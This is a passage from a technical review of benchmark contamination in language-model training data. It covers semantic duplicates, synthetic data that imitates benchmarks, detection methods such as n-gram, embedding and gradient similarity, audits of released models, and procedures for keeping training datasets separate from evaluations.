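| Matching strings of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching runs of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
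| Code embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.8 | not tested | 0.20% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These duplicates came from data that the Olmo team had already decontaminated, which probably removed some of the easier cases. The figures are therefore a better guide to what a filter misses than to everything it catches. Even so, a developer who runs a second filter of the same kind will find very little of what the first one missed.

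### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark of a related skill. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples.

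They made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, they changed parts of the logic tree behind a mystery but kept the culprit, then generated a new story. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the clues, shuffled them, or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, a model reworded each task and wrote new Python solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
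|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
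| Shuffled, swapped and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR result is what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization: a large gain that extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related one. The training data contains no duplicates of the unseen items, only other murder mysteries from the same source. The unseen half still gained as much as the seen half, so duplicating particular items contributed almost nothing to the 20-point rise. The difference between the halves estimates the item leakage term in the first section's sum. This estimate is about zero here and about 14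 points for exact duplicates of MBPP.

The gain on MuSR therefore came from practice on MuSR-like mysteries with good reasoning to imitate. The choice of teacher also affected the score. In a shorter run on exact duplicates, the student scored 87.1% with reasoning from Opus and 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, slightly below the teachers' own scores of 91.6% and 84.0%.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication drives the gains, because training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely helped. This comparison is weak for MuSR because the corpus contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, and even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. Freshly generated mysteries that duplicated no test item would have been a better comparison, and the result on the unseen half suggests that training on them would have raised scores just as much as training on duplicates.

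The MuSR control is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement in solving mysteries.

ZebraLogic does not fit the pattern well. Most kinds of semantic duplicate made little difference, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that making three changes at once made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so it had seen many of the items labeled unseen.

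Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Exact duplicates had no effect on HumanEval. One likely reason is that the generator had to write several structurally different solutions to each task and explain each line in a comment, which makes decent material for learning Python. But HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the two benchmarks share a format as well as a skill. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points.

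### A more realistic dose

Training a model only on duplicates exposes it to a far higher proportion of them than it would get in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. About 40% of the sampled texts in the top 0.1% by similarity to an MBPP item were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 4 in 10,000.

The researchers applied this rate to MuSR. They made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen items, then replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples in an ordinary instruction dataset with these 500 duplicates. One comparison dataset had no duplicates, and another had four exact copies of each seen item. They trained three base models on each dataset for ten epochs (passes through the data). The table shows final accuracy on the unseen items.

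| Model | No duplicates | 500 semantic duplicates | 500 exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The mysteries have two suspects, so the Olmo base model's starting score of 49.8% was about what guessing would give. After five epochs, the Olmo models trained with and without duplicates were level, and part of the later gap came from the model trained without them getting worse. The Qwen results are more convincing because the difference was already significant after five epochs.

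The experiment may describe data generated deliberately to target a benchmark better than the accidental duplication it set out to imitate. Its rate of four duplicates per item comes from MBPP, whose short Python exercises are common on the web, whereas MuSR has no natural duplicates in the Olmo data. Because each of the 125 MuSR items received its own four duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Nobody would collect that many by accident, but a developer generating data to improve a MuSR score could easily devote 5% of a mixture to it.

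### Benchmark-like data that duplicates nothing

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues studied this deliberate kind in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (ICML 2026). They use "benchmaxxing" to mean training on synthetic data that imitates a benchmark without containing its test set. They compared it with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes.

Their measure, the Inflation Score, compares the benchmark with a held-out set that requires the same capability. It is the amount by which the added data widens the accuracy gap between the two:

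$$I = \big(A^{\text{data}}_{\text{bench}} - A^{\text{data}}_{\text{held}}\big) - \big(A^{0}_{\text{bench}} - A^{0}_{\text{held}}\big).$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, the superscript "data" marks the model trained on the added data, and 0 marks the baseline trained without it. Suppose the baseline scores 40 on the benchmark and 38 on the held-out set, and the new model scores 60 and 45. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13, which is also the benchmark's 20-point gain minus the held-out set's 7-point gain. The score subtracts the baseline gap because the held-out set may be slightly harder to begin with.

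The measured inflation depends largely on the choice of held-out set. If we apply the formula to the MuSR results above, the most altered duplicates inflated the score by 20 points with TrueDetective as the held-out set, but by about zero with the unseen half of MuSR. TrueDetective is too hard to count as capability-matched. The unseen half shares MuSR's format, source and recurring patterns, so any shortcuts the model learned from these also raise its score on that half, and the comparison can't reveal them.

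Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-like synthetic data can inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set. How much direct training inflates scores depends on the amount of contamination. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained small models on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, and scores rose with both the number of copies and model size.

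To find out what the models had learned, Thankaraj and colleagues wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. For example, a question about a baker who makes 24 rolls and sells three bags of five might become one about a plant that makes 24 valves and ships three crates of five, with nine left over in both cases. Models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they relied on something specific to how GSM8K poses problems.

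The best current models may not fail in the same way. GSM-Symbolic makes new versions of GSM8K problems from templates, for instance by changing the numbers, and in 2024 it exposed weaknesses in many models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post that tested 2026 frontier models on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, concludes that those findings no longer apply to frontier models. School arithmetic is now so easy for these models that a shortcut would hardly affect their scores.

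Scores still drop when harder tasks are changed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a comparison between DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks for agents, and MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of each drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder. The Inflation Score's baseline would correct for that, but it requires a version of the model trained without the suspect data, which only the developer can produce.

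### Detecting the signal instead of the text

Since benchmark-like data need not share wording or subject with the test, Thankaraj and colleagues tried comparing gradients. A training example $x$ has a gradient $g_x$, the direction in which the model's weights should move to increase its error on that example. Training takes a small step of size $\eta$ the other way. For a test item $z$, the effect on the error $L$ is approximately

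$$L(z;\,\theta - \eta g_x) \approx L(z;\,\theta) - \eta\, g_x \cdot g_z,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the two gradients point the same way, learning $x$ also improves the model on $z$, however different the two texts look. Thankaraj and colleagues found that gradient similarity detected specialization in a benchmark better than embedding-based decontamination did, though imperfectly.

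An analysis in *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests why. It found that the form of synthetic data affected the training signal far more than its subject did. The analysis used a small Qwen model to compute gradients, compressed by random projection, for synthetic data made from two collections, one of long reading passages and one of patient records. Question-and-answer examples from the two collections had an average gradient similarity of at least 0.94, while questions and synthetic documents made from the same collection scored no more than 0.26.

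Gradient similarity should therefore detect the format practice that embedding filters miss, but it may flag too much. If questions about short stories produce almost the same gradients as questions about patients, a strict gradient filter for a medical benchmark could remove nearly every question-and-answer example in the training set, including those that teach something useful. Gradient similarity seems better suited to warning developers that a dataset will act as practice for a certain test than to deciding which examples to delete.

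Embedding similarity is also a poor guide to which examples raise a score. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes a Qwen model that improved on GSM8K after training on synthetic text. To check whether text close to the benchmark was responsible, the researchers split the training set at a cosine similarity of 0.35 to the nearest GSM8K item and trained one model on each part. The two learning curves were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers take this as evidence that closeness to the benchmark doesn't explain the gain. The result supports that conclusion for similarity in subject matter, but both parts could share a style of working through problems, which an embedding might not register.

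Another approach combines several weak signals. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, a paper first posted in November 2025, proposes a detector with four levels:

1. **Wording.** It checks whether the model finds even the least likely words of a test item unusually predictable, a sign that it has seen them.
2. **Meaning.** It looks for training examples that are close to test items in embedding space and form unusually tight clusters around them.
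3. **Reasoning.** It compares the steps of worked solutions.
4. **Performance.** It measures how far accuracy falls when GPT-4 paraphrases the test questions.

Mehta tested it on 450 items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, using contamination created for the test. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of contaminated examples that a method finds with the share of examples it flags that are in fact contaminated.

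| Type of contamination | 13-word runs | Best earlier method | Mehta's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Paraphrases | 0.400 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
| Similar topics and problem types | 0.165 | 0.550 | 0.755 |
| Similar reasoning | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

Mehta reports an average improvement of 26.5% on the third type over a baseline of 0.49. But one earlier method reached 0.55, and the lead over that method is about 20 points.

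These scores would probably be lower on a real corpus, where contaminated examples are rare. Suppose a detector finds 80% of contaminated examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the corpus is contaminated, 94% of the examples it flags are contaminated, but that falls to 14% if only 1% of the corpus is. It is also unclear whether everything in the third type should count as contamination, because it includes new mathematics problems similar to those in GSM8K. A developer who removed all of these would have little data left for teaching school mathematics.

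### Inflation in released models

It is harder to establish how common inflation is among released models. Thankaraj and colleagues audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in their experiments.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found much less inflation. It divided recent benchmarks into those that developers probably optimize for and those they probably don't, then estimated each model's general capability from each group. If developers were inflating scores in the first group, its estimates should be higher. They were higher by only 0.12 capability units on average, hardly more than when the benchmarks were divided at random. The paper therefore found no statistically significant evidence of optimization for particular benchmarks or of selective reporting.

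The two results may be compatible. An average over many models can hide a few badly inflated ones, and the audit covers only models with public weights. A comparison between two groups of benchmarks also cannot detect an advantage that applies to both. If practice with multiple-choice questions helps on every multiple-choice test, as the experiments on MMLU suggest, it raises both estimates and leaves the difference unchanged.

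In some recent models, the test items themselves have leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a probe of four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had appeared in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, less than 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

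The paper then marks every leaked item as wrong and recalculates the scores. ERNIE's average falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which takes it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's falls by 1.5 points. The adjustment overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve an item it has also memorized. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. The adjustment is also too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't count reworded items or anything the model has learned but doesn't recite.

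Benchmark items that leaked into a base model's pretraining data also make alignment data harder to test. Suppose a developer fine-tunes such a model on synthetic conversations and its GSM8K score rises. The conversations may have taught the model some arithmetic or a clearer way to present an answer, or they may have made it better at reproducing solutions it memorized in pretraining. A search of the conversations would find no GSM8K items in any of these cases.

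Agents show subtler signs of contamination. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks the agent to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. A judge found possible hidden rules like these in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some hidden rules may be easy to guess, since vocal ranges are standard in chorale writing, but guessing alone wouldn't easily explain the difference between the two versions.

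### Narrow and broad training data

If training on benchmark-like data produces narrow gains, it might also leave traces inside the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in *Benchmark Shadows*. They use "benchmark shadow" to mean a gain on targeted tests without a proportional gain in broader ability. They contrast benchmark-aligned data, which concentrates on a narrow set of patterns, with coverage-expanding data, which adds variety.

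Researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch four times, on about 1.2 trillion tokens each time. The first run used varied data throughout, and the second used the same data but kept the learning rate high. In the third, the first half of training used only a tenth of the usual examples, each repeated ten times. In the fourth, the first half used examples that a larger model had rewritten in more common words and standard forms. Both of these runs used the varied data for the second half.

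Zou and colleagues examined the weights instead of benchmark scores. For each weight matrix, they calculated an exponent describing the distribution of its singular values, then counted the matrices with an exponent between 2 and 6, a range often associated with good training. At the end of training, the share was 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% after repetition and 77.2% after rewriting. They conclude that a model can recover from repetition but that losing variety does lasting damage.

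The evidence for lasting damage is weak. The percentages are consistent with a total of 224 matrices, seven in each of the model's 32 layers, so the gap between varied and rewritten data is three matrices. The run with the high learning rate ended at 61.2%, a much larger difference that had nothing to do with the data. Zou and colleagues also report irregularities in the upper layers after rewriting, which support their view somewhat better. But neither concentrated run used data modelled on a benchmark, so the experiment tests repetition and loss of variety, which benchmark targeting might cause.

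Their comparison of released models is closer to the question but is only correlational. AndesVL-4B, a model that handles images and text, scores 73.3 on MathVista, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-4B's 73.7. On MathVision, another test of mathematics with images, AndesVL-4B scores 27.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B scores 51.6. A benchmark shadow would produce a gap like this, but the two models differ in much more than their data.

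*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, provides better evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of targeting. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), selects existing documents instead of generating new ones. It embeds examples from the benchmarks' training sets along with a sample of web documents, then scores each sampled document by its best similarity rank for any single benchmark example. A small classifier is trained to predict these scores for the whole collection, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

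In experiments covering more than 500 models, those trained on data chosen to match ten standard benchmarks needed only 35–55% of the compute that the best existing filters required to reach the same accuracy on those benchmarks. As with MuSR, the benefit came from general resemblance to the benchmarks rather than from leaked test items. Matching documents to the benchmarks' test sets gave an average score of 62.4, while matching them to the training sets gave 62.3, and removing documents that overlapped with the test sets changed the score by only 0.2 points. No search for test items would have detected this effect.

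Targeting one benchmark also affected scores on others. Models scored 53.0% on MMLU when the documents matched MMLU and 47.6% when they matched SciQ, a set of science exam questions. When the documents matched PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the MMLU score was 27.0%, barely above guessing. Documents similar to science questions probably teach science, which is useful transfer. But models of this size are barely large enough to beat guessing on MMLU, so some of the gain may come from training on more question-and-answer text.

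The cost appears on benchmarks outside the target. The table compares larger runs of 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the developers chose the data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With DCLM-Baseline, a general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the general filter, targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1. Someone who saw only the scores on those ten would choose the model that is worse on most of the tests. The model that targeted the other 39 did about as well as the general filter on the ten it had not targeted. In further tests, results on the ten held-out benchmarks stayed flat as the number of targets grew from one to five, then improved as the researchers added more. Variety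 among the targets seems to matter more than whether a developer targets benchmarks at all.

Some researchers argue that including all common tasks in the training data is now a legitimate goal, because a model that has practised nearly everything people ask for is useful even if it generalizes poorly to anything new. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their project. They reply that developers who take this approach should say openly that they no longer keep training and test tasks apart, and that a model that covers familiar tasks well may still not handle unfamiliar ones.

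The objection is most persuasive when a benchmark tests the tasks users bring. People do ask for short Python functions, and a model that has seen every common exercise will serve them well. But few people need a chatbot to solve murder mysteries generated from a logic tree, which MuSR uses to represent multistep reasoning in general. A 20-point gain from practising these mysteries therefore matters little unless the model's reasoning also improves elsewhere. Most alignment benchmarks also rely on proxies, using a few hundred trick questions or harmful requests to represent how a model will behave in situations that nobody has written down.

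## Building datasets that do not share signal

Developers can also try to prevent shared signal before they generate any data, by building each task's dataset from material that no other task's dataset or test uses. Filtering then becomes a last check. Filtering alone is not enough, because the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed about 90% or more of the reworded test items. None of the projects described below keeps its datasets fully separate, but developers have documented some of the steps for doing so. The other steps follow from the experiments on format, style and judges.

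| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the benchmarks, answer formats and test judges before generating data | Partly documented |
| 2. Take seed prompts, skill lists, templates and examples from sources that no other dataset or test uses | Inferred |
| 3. Record where every item came from | Partly documented |
| 4. Split the data by source family, not by item | Documented |
| 5. Use generators and preference judges unrelated to the test judge | Inferred |
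| 6. Check every dataset against every benchmark | Documented |

### Choosing tests and sources

Choosing the evaluation comes first because a developer can't keep training data separate from a test that nobody has chosen yet. The Tülu 3 team picked one set of benchmarks to guide development and another whose scores they ignored until the models were finished.

An experiment from the same project, reported in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), shows why the sources matter. The researchers had GPT-4o write requests with checkable constraints. They took all 25 constraint types from IFEval and wrote 33 example instructions by hand. Each prompt gave GPT-4o one example and a persona, a short description of an invented person, to vary the subject. This produced 29,980 training pairs. When the researchers left out this dataset and their other persona-based data, the 8-billion-parameter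 model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Its score on IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 other constraints, barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0.

The requests were new and their subjects varied, so most of the 19-point gain probably came from training on IFEval's own constraint types. Preference training later raised the IFEval-OOD score to 23.9, so that benchmark was not too difficult for scores to improve.

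Data that targets a skill can still teach it. When trained without its mathematics data, the same model scored 8 points lower on MATH and 9 points lower on DeepMind Mathematics, which was not used in development. A developer can therefore target the same skill with data that doesn't come from the benchmark. For constraint following, the developer could collect constraints from newspaper style guides, application forms and the rules of online shops, without consulting IFEval's list.

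If each dataset had its own single template, the model could learn to recognise the task by its layout. It seems better to vary the templates within each dataset and keep the test's template out of every dataset.

The datasets cannot be completely separated. Short Python exercises look much alike whoever writes them, and any two sets of questions share the question format. The procedure can only remove shared features that neither task needs.

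### Recording ancestry

To keep sources apart, a developer has to know what they are. A useful record would list each item's seed text, the generator and the full prompt it received, any judge, and the dataset the item was copied from.

The examples in a generator's prompt are easy to overlook. SWE-smith excludes all 12 SWE-bench repositories, but Kang and colleagues point out that its makers used a problem statement from SWE-bench Verified as a style example when generating problem reports. They conclude that using different repositories doesn't prove that the data is independent of the benchmark's text.

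Datasets with different names and publishers can also share generator models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model on 17 public datasets, and lists the models that wrote many of the responses. Qwen3 models contributed to at least four of the datasets and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to at least three. Someone who saw only the 17 names could easily overestimate how independent the datasets are.

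A dataset's sources are hard to reconstruct after it has been built. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, describes a set of prompts in OLMo 2's preference data that came from many fine-tuning datasets. Because the set doesn't attribute prompts to their sources, the researchers couldn't determine how much unused material remained in those sources. Anyone tracing a benchmark's wording through this data would have the same difficulty. The Tülu 3 team did some of the necessary work when checking licences, tracing the parts of composite datasets by hand and removing one part of UltraFeedback as a result.

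*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) uses such records to make training and test tasks share content deliberately, so that agents can apply what they learn from one to the other. It breaks a business workflow into small rules that a model couldn't know in advance, such as one company's expiry date for invoices, then spreads the rules over five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. A table records which rules each task contains, so the researchers know what the agent had the chance to learn. A developer who wants to keep two datasets separate could use the same kind of table to check that no rule, template or constraint type appears in both.

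### Splitting by source family

A source family is a group of items derived from the same original, such as a task and the harder versions made from it. Randomly splitting individual items can put a task in the training set and its harder version in the test set. The second section's questions about a company's conduct guidelines have this weakness, and holding out whole passages would have avoided it.

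In their work on faster training for agents, Kang and colleagues split one of their datasets, SETA-Env, by task family. It has 4,567 terminal tasks, of which 1,312 are altered versions of other tasks. They grouped all the tasks into 3,474 families and put 3,300 families in the training set and 174 in the development set. An altered task stays with its family even if the original is missing from the release. For SWE-smith, they converted the names of copied repositories back to the originals, then split by repository, with 124 for training and 7 for development.

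The same protocol applies to benchmarks. Reviewers look for matching identifiers, instructions, solutions and tests, then inspect the sources of possible paraphrases and altered versions. If they confirm that a training task derives from a benchmark task, they exclude the training task's entire family before splitting the data. If they can't decide, they record the case as ambiguous rather than clean.

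Excluding a whole family of tasks removes related tasks that no word search would find, but it can be wasteful. If one task in a family of 40 is a confirmed copy, the developer loses all 40, including some that may have little to do with the benchmark. The method also depends on someone noticing the first copy.

### Keeping generators away from the test judge

The preference leakage experiments imply that the model judging a test should be unrelated to the models that wrote or ranked the training data. Developers don't always follow this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2,852 recordings of DeepSeek-V4-Pro working in a terminal. On VitaBench, a test of customer-service tasks such as food delivery and travel, the paper used DeepSeek-V4-Pro both to play the user and to judge the Qwen model's work.

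The paper reports an 11.3% improvement on VitaBench. This gain may be entirely real, because the judge model scores against a fixed rubric, which leaves less room for its preferences to affect the score than choosing the nicer of two replies would. Rescoring with a judge from another model family would test this. The paper's gains on Terminal-Bench don't depend on a judge, because programs check the result of each task.

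A judge unrelated to the generators is hard to find because many models have trained on the output of others, and their developers don't always say which ones. When the benchmark prescribes a judge, whoever builds the dataset can only choose different generators.

### Tülu 3's overlap rule

Lambert and colleagues give an exact rule for checking datasets against benchmarks. They compare only the prompts, because developers often replace a dataset's responses. For a test item $z$ and a training item $x$, the overlap is

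$$o(z,x) = \frac{\text{tokens of } z \text{ that lie in an 8-gram also found in } x}{\text{all tokens of } z}.$$

A test item overlaps with a dataset if $o(z,x)$ is more than 0.5 for at least one training item. The dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the items in any evaluation.

If a test prompt has 40 tokens, a training prompt that shares one run of 18 tokens with it covers 45% of it, which is too little to count as an overlap. Two shared runs of 12 tokens cover 60%, which is enough. Five shared runs of seven tokens cover nothing, because a run must have at least eight tokens to count. In an evaluation with 500 items, a training dataset of any size passes if it overlaps with ten items but is considered contaminated if it overlaps with eleven.

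The team also tried embeddings but found it hard to tell paraphrases from merely similar text. Matching 8-grams did catch some altered items, such as mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers.

If a dataset overlapped with an unseen evaluation, one reserved for finished models, the team dropped the whole dataset. If it overlapped with a development evaluation, they dropped it only when the model did about as well without it. Otherwise they deleted only the matching examples. NuminaMath-TIR, a set of mathematics problems, lost 11.3% of its examples this way because it overlapped with MATH.

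Dropping the whole dataset is a sensible precaution for unseen evaluations, since a dataset that contains some test items word for word may well contain others in different words. The rule for development evaluations tends to keep the datasets whose leaks helped most, because removing a dataset is more likely to lower the development score if it was leaking test items. Deleting the matching examples removes the exact copies but leaves the reworded ones.

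### Later versions of the check

*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the 8-grams and the 50% threshold, applies them to the data for SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, and removes the portions that match. Two exceptions are meant to reduce false matches. The filter ignores generic phrases, which the developers identified for each benchmark by reading the matches. In mathematics data, it also ignores runs made up mostly of single characters, usually symbols. These exceptions save useful examples, but sometimes an equation is all that distinguishes one problem from another. About half of ZebraLogic still ended up in the reinforcement learning data.

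Chang and colleagues checked their 9 million training examples against each of ten benchmarks. They took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and dropped any training example that contained at least half of them. Unlike the Tülu 3 team, they searched the whole conversation, including responses and tool output. They removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from a single synthetic collection of terminal tasks. The search also flagged 11,874 examples for SWE-bench Verified, but the team kept them because the matching text was ordinary testing code that also appeared in one benchmark task.

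The team checked mathematics and science tests more closely. Comparing every eight-word phrase found 26 contaminated pairs of training and test items, and an embedding search followed by manual review found another 42. Most of the 68 confirmed pairs were exact or lightly reformatted copies. The team removed 658 examples at this stage, including all the borderline cases.

Counting matches for each source before mixing shows where the overlap comes from. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, lists 2,019 removals from the 264,257 examples in the Magpie part of SmolTalk2, a successor to SmolTalk. The rewriting and summarising parts lost only 17 of about 141,000 examples. This fits the earlier finding that a generator asked to invent prompts can reproduce ones it has seen. But a high removal rate doesn't always indicate contamination. One multilingual dataset lost 17.41% of its examples,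 mostly to false matches.

The developers of the terminal agent trained on DeepSeek's recordings compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmark groups, or about 5 million pairs. No pair shared a run of 13 tokens. They then ranked the pairs by several measures of shared wording and symbols and had GPT-5.6 Luna read the 190 most similar in full. It classified none as contaminated. This is good evidence against copying and light paraphrasing, but a duplicate in quite different words would probably have ranked too low to be reviewed.

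### Separate, pooled or shared data

Once the data is ready, a developer can arrange it in three ways:

| Arrangement | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset and one model per benchmark | What each dataset does to every benchmark by itself | Several models to train, test and maintain |
| Separate datasets pooled into one model | Whether the gains survive together | Extra training runs to find out which dataset caused what |
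| One shared dataset and one model | The total gain on each benchmark | Low, but the causes are hard to separate |

Training a separate model on each dataset gives the clearest evidence of that dataset's side effects. If a model trained only on travel planning improves at medical explanations, the medical dataset can't be the reason. H3Fusion's separately trained models showed this kind of side effect when training on TruthfulQA sharply reduced the number of responses flagged as harmful. Separate training doesn't stop a dataset from inflating scores on the benchmark for its own task, though. A model trained only on IFEval's constraint types would still get an inflated IFEval score.

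Training separate models mostly adds work in testing and upkeep. If the datasets don't overlap, training six models, each on one dataset, takes about as many examples as training one model on all six. But testing six models on six benchmarks gives 36 results instead of six, and each model may also need its own copy of some general conversation data. The Olmo team used 10–20% of its computing on evaluation while developing just one 7-billion-parameter model. Users also generally want one model that can do everything.

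Some developers use separate models only as a diagnostic. The Tülu 3 team first built a data mixture and a model for each skill, ignoring the other benchmarks, to estimate the highest score they could reach on that skill. They then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. By contrast, Kang and colleagues never mixed SWE-smith with SETA-Env, and tested each on its own benchmark.

A dataset that shares signal is the easiest to build but the least useful for explaining a gain. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity Instruct*, selected data from a pool of over 100 million instructions. They favoured mathematics examples that resembled the training prompts of GSM8K and MATH, and programming examples that resembled prompts from HumanEval. HumanEval has no training set, so the test itself guided the selection. They later used embeddings to filter out instructions that were too similar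 to benchmark items. Mistral-7B's HumanEval score rose from 14.0 to 59.8 after training on the finished data, but it is impossible to tell from the score how much of the gain came from the data's resemblance to the benchmark.

### How pooling brings the signal back

Datasets built separately can still affect each other's benchmarks once they are pooled, because they all change the same weights. The Tülu 3 models learned to write their answers in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires, and then also used it on DeepMind Mathematics, which doesn't require it. Lambert and colleagues found that this often interfered with the reasoning and prevented the marking program from finding the answer. The habit lowered the score here, but it would have raised the score on another test that expected LaTeX.

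A common generator has the same effect. For the preference data in *Olmo 3*, a large Qwen3 model wrote all the chosen responses and a very small one wrote all the rejected ones. The 200,000 prompts came from more than 20 datasets covering conversation, mathematics, programming, safety and other areas. Any difference in style between the two Qwen models would have linked these datasets, however carefully someone had kept their prompts apart. This didn't damage safety, whereas it did in the experiments on pairs labelled by source. During training on this data, the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 64.8 to 65.3 and its AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6.

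The Olmo team also measured how individual datasets affected other benchmarks. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples, added as many as 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. The table shows some of the scores.

| Training data | MATH | MMLU | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 74.6 | 52.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| With verified mathematics | 82.0 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
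| With constraint following | 74.5 | 64.1 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| With safety | 74.2 | 53.8 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| With multilingual conversation | 74.0 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| With general conversation | 74.0 | 58.3 | 38.5 | 48.8 |

The MATH score rose only with mathematics data, but the AlpacaEval score rose by about 8 to 20 points with every dataset the team added. It rose 14 points with safety data, which is unlikely to have made the model that much more helpful. A simpler explanation is that the base mix taught long reasoning, and almost any other data taught the model to write an ordinary reply. The added data also made the training sets up to twice as large. Training a model on 100,000 more examples of the base mix would show how much the larger size mattered.

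The team kept at least part of every dataset because each one helped on at least one evaluation. With nine benchmarks, a dataset can easily pass this test by chance. If a useless dataset had an even chance of raising each score through noise, and the scores varied independently, it would raise at least one of the nine 99.8% of the time.

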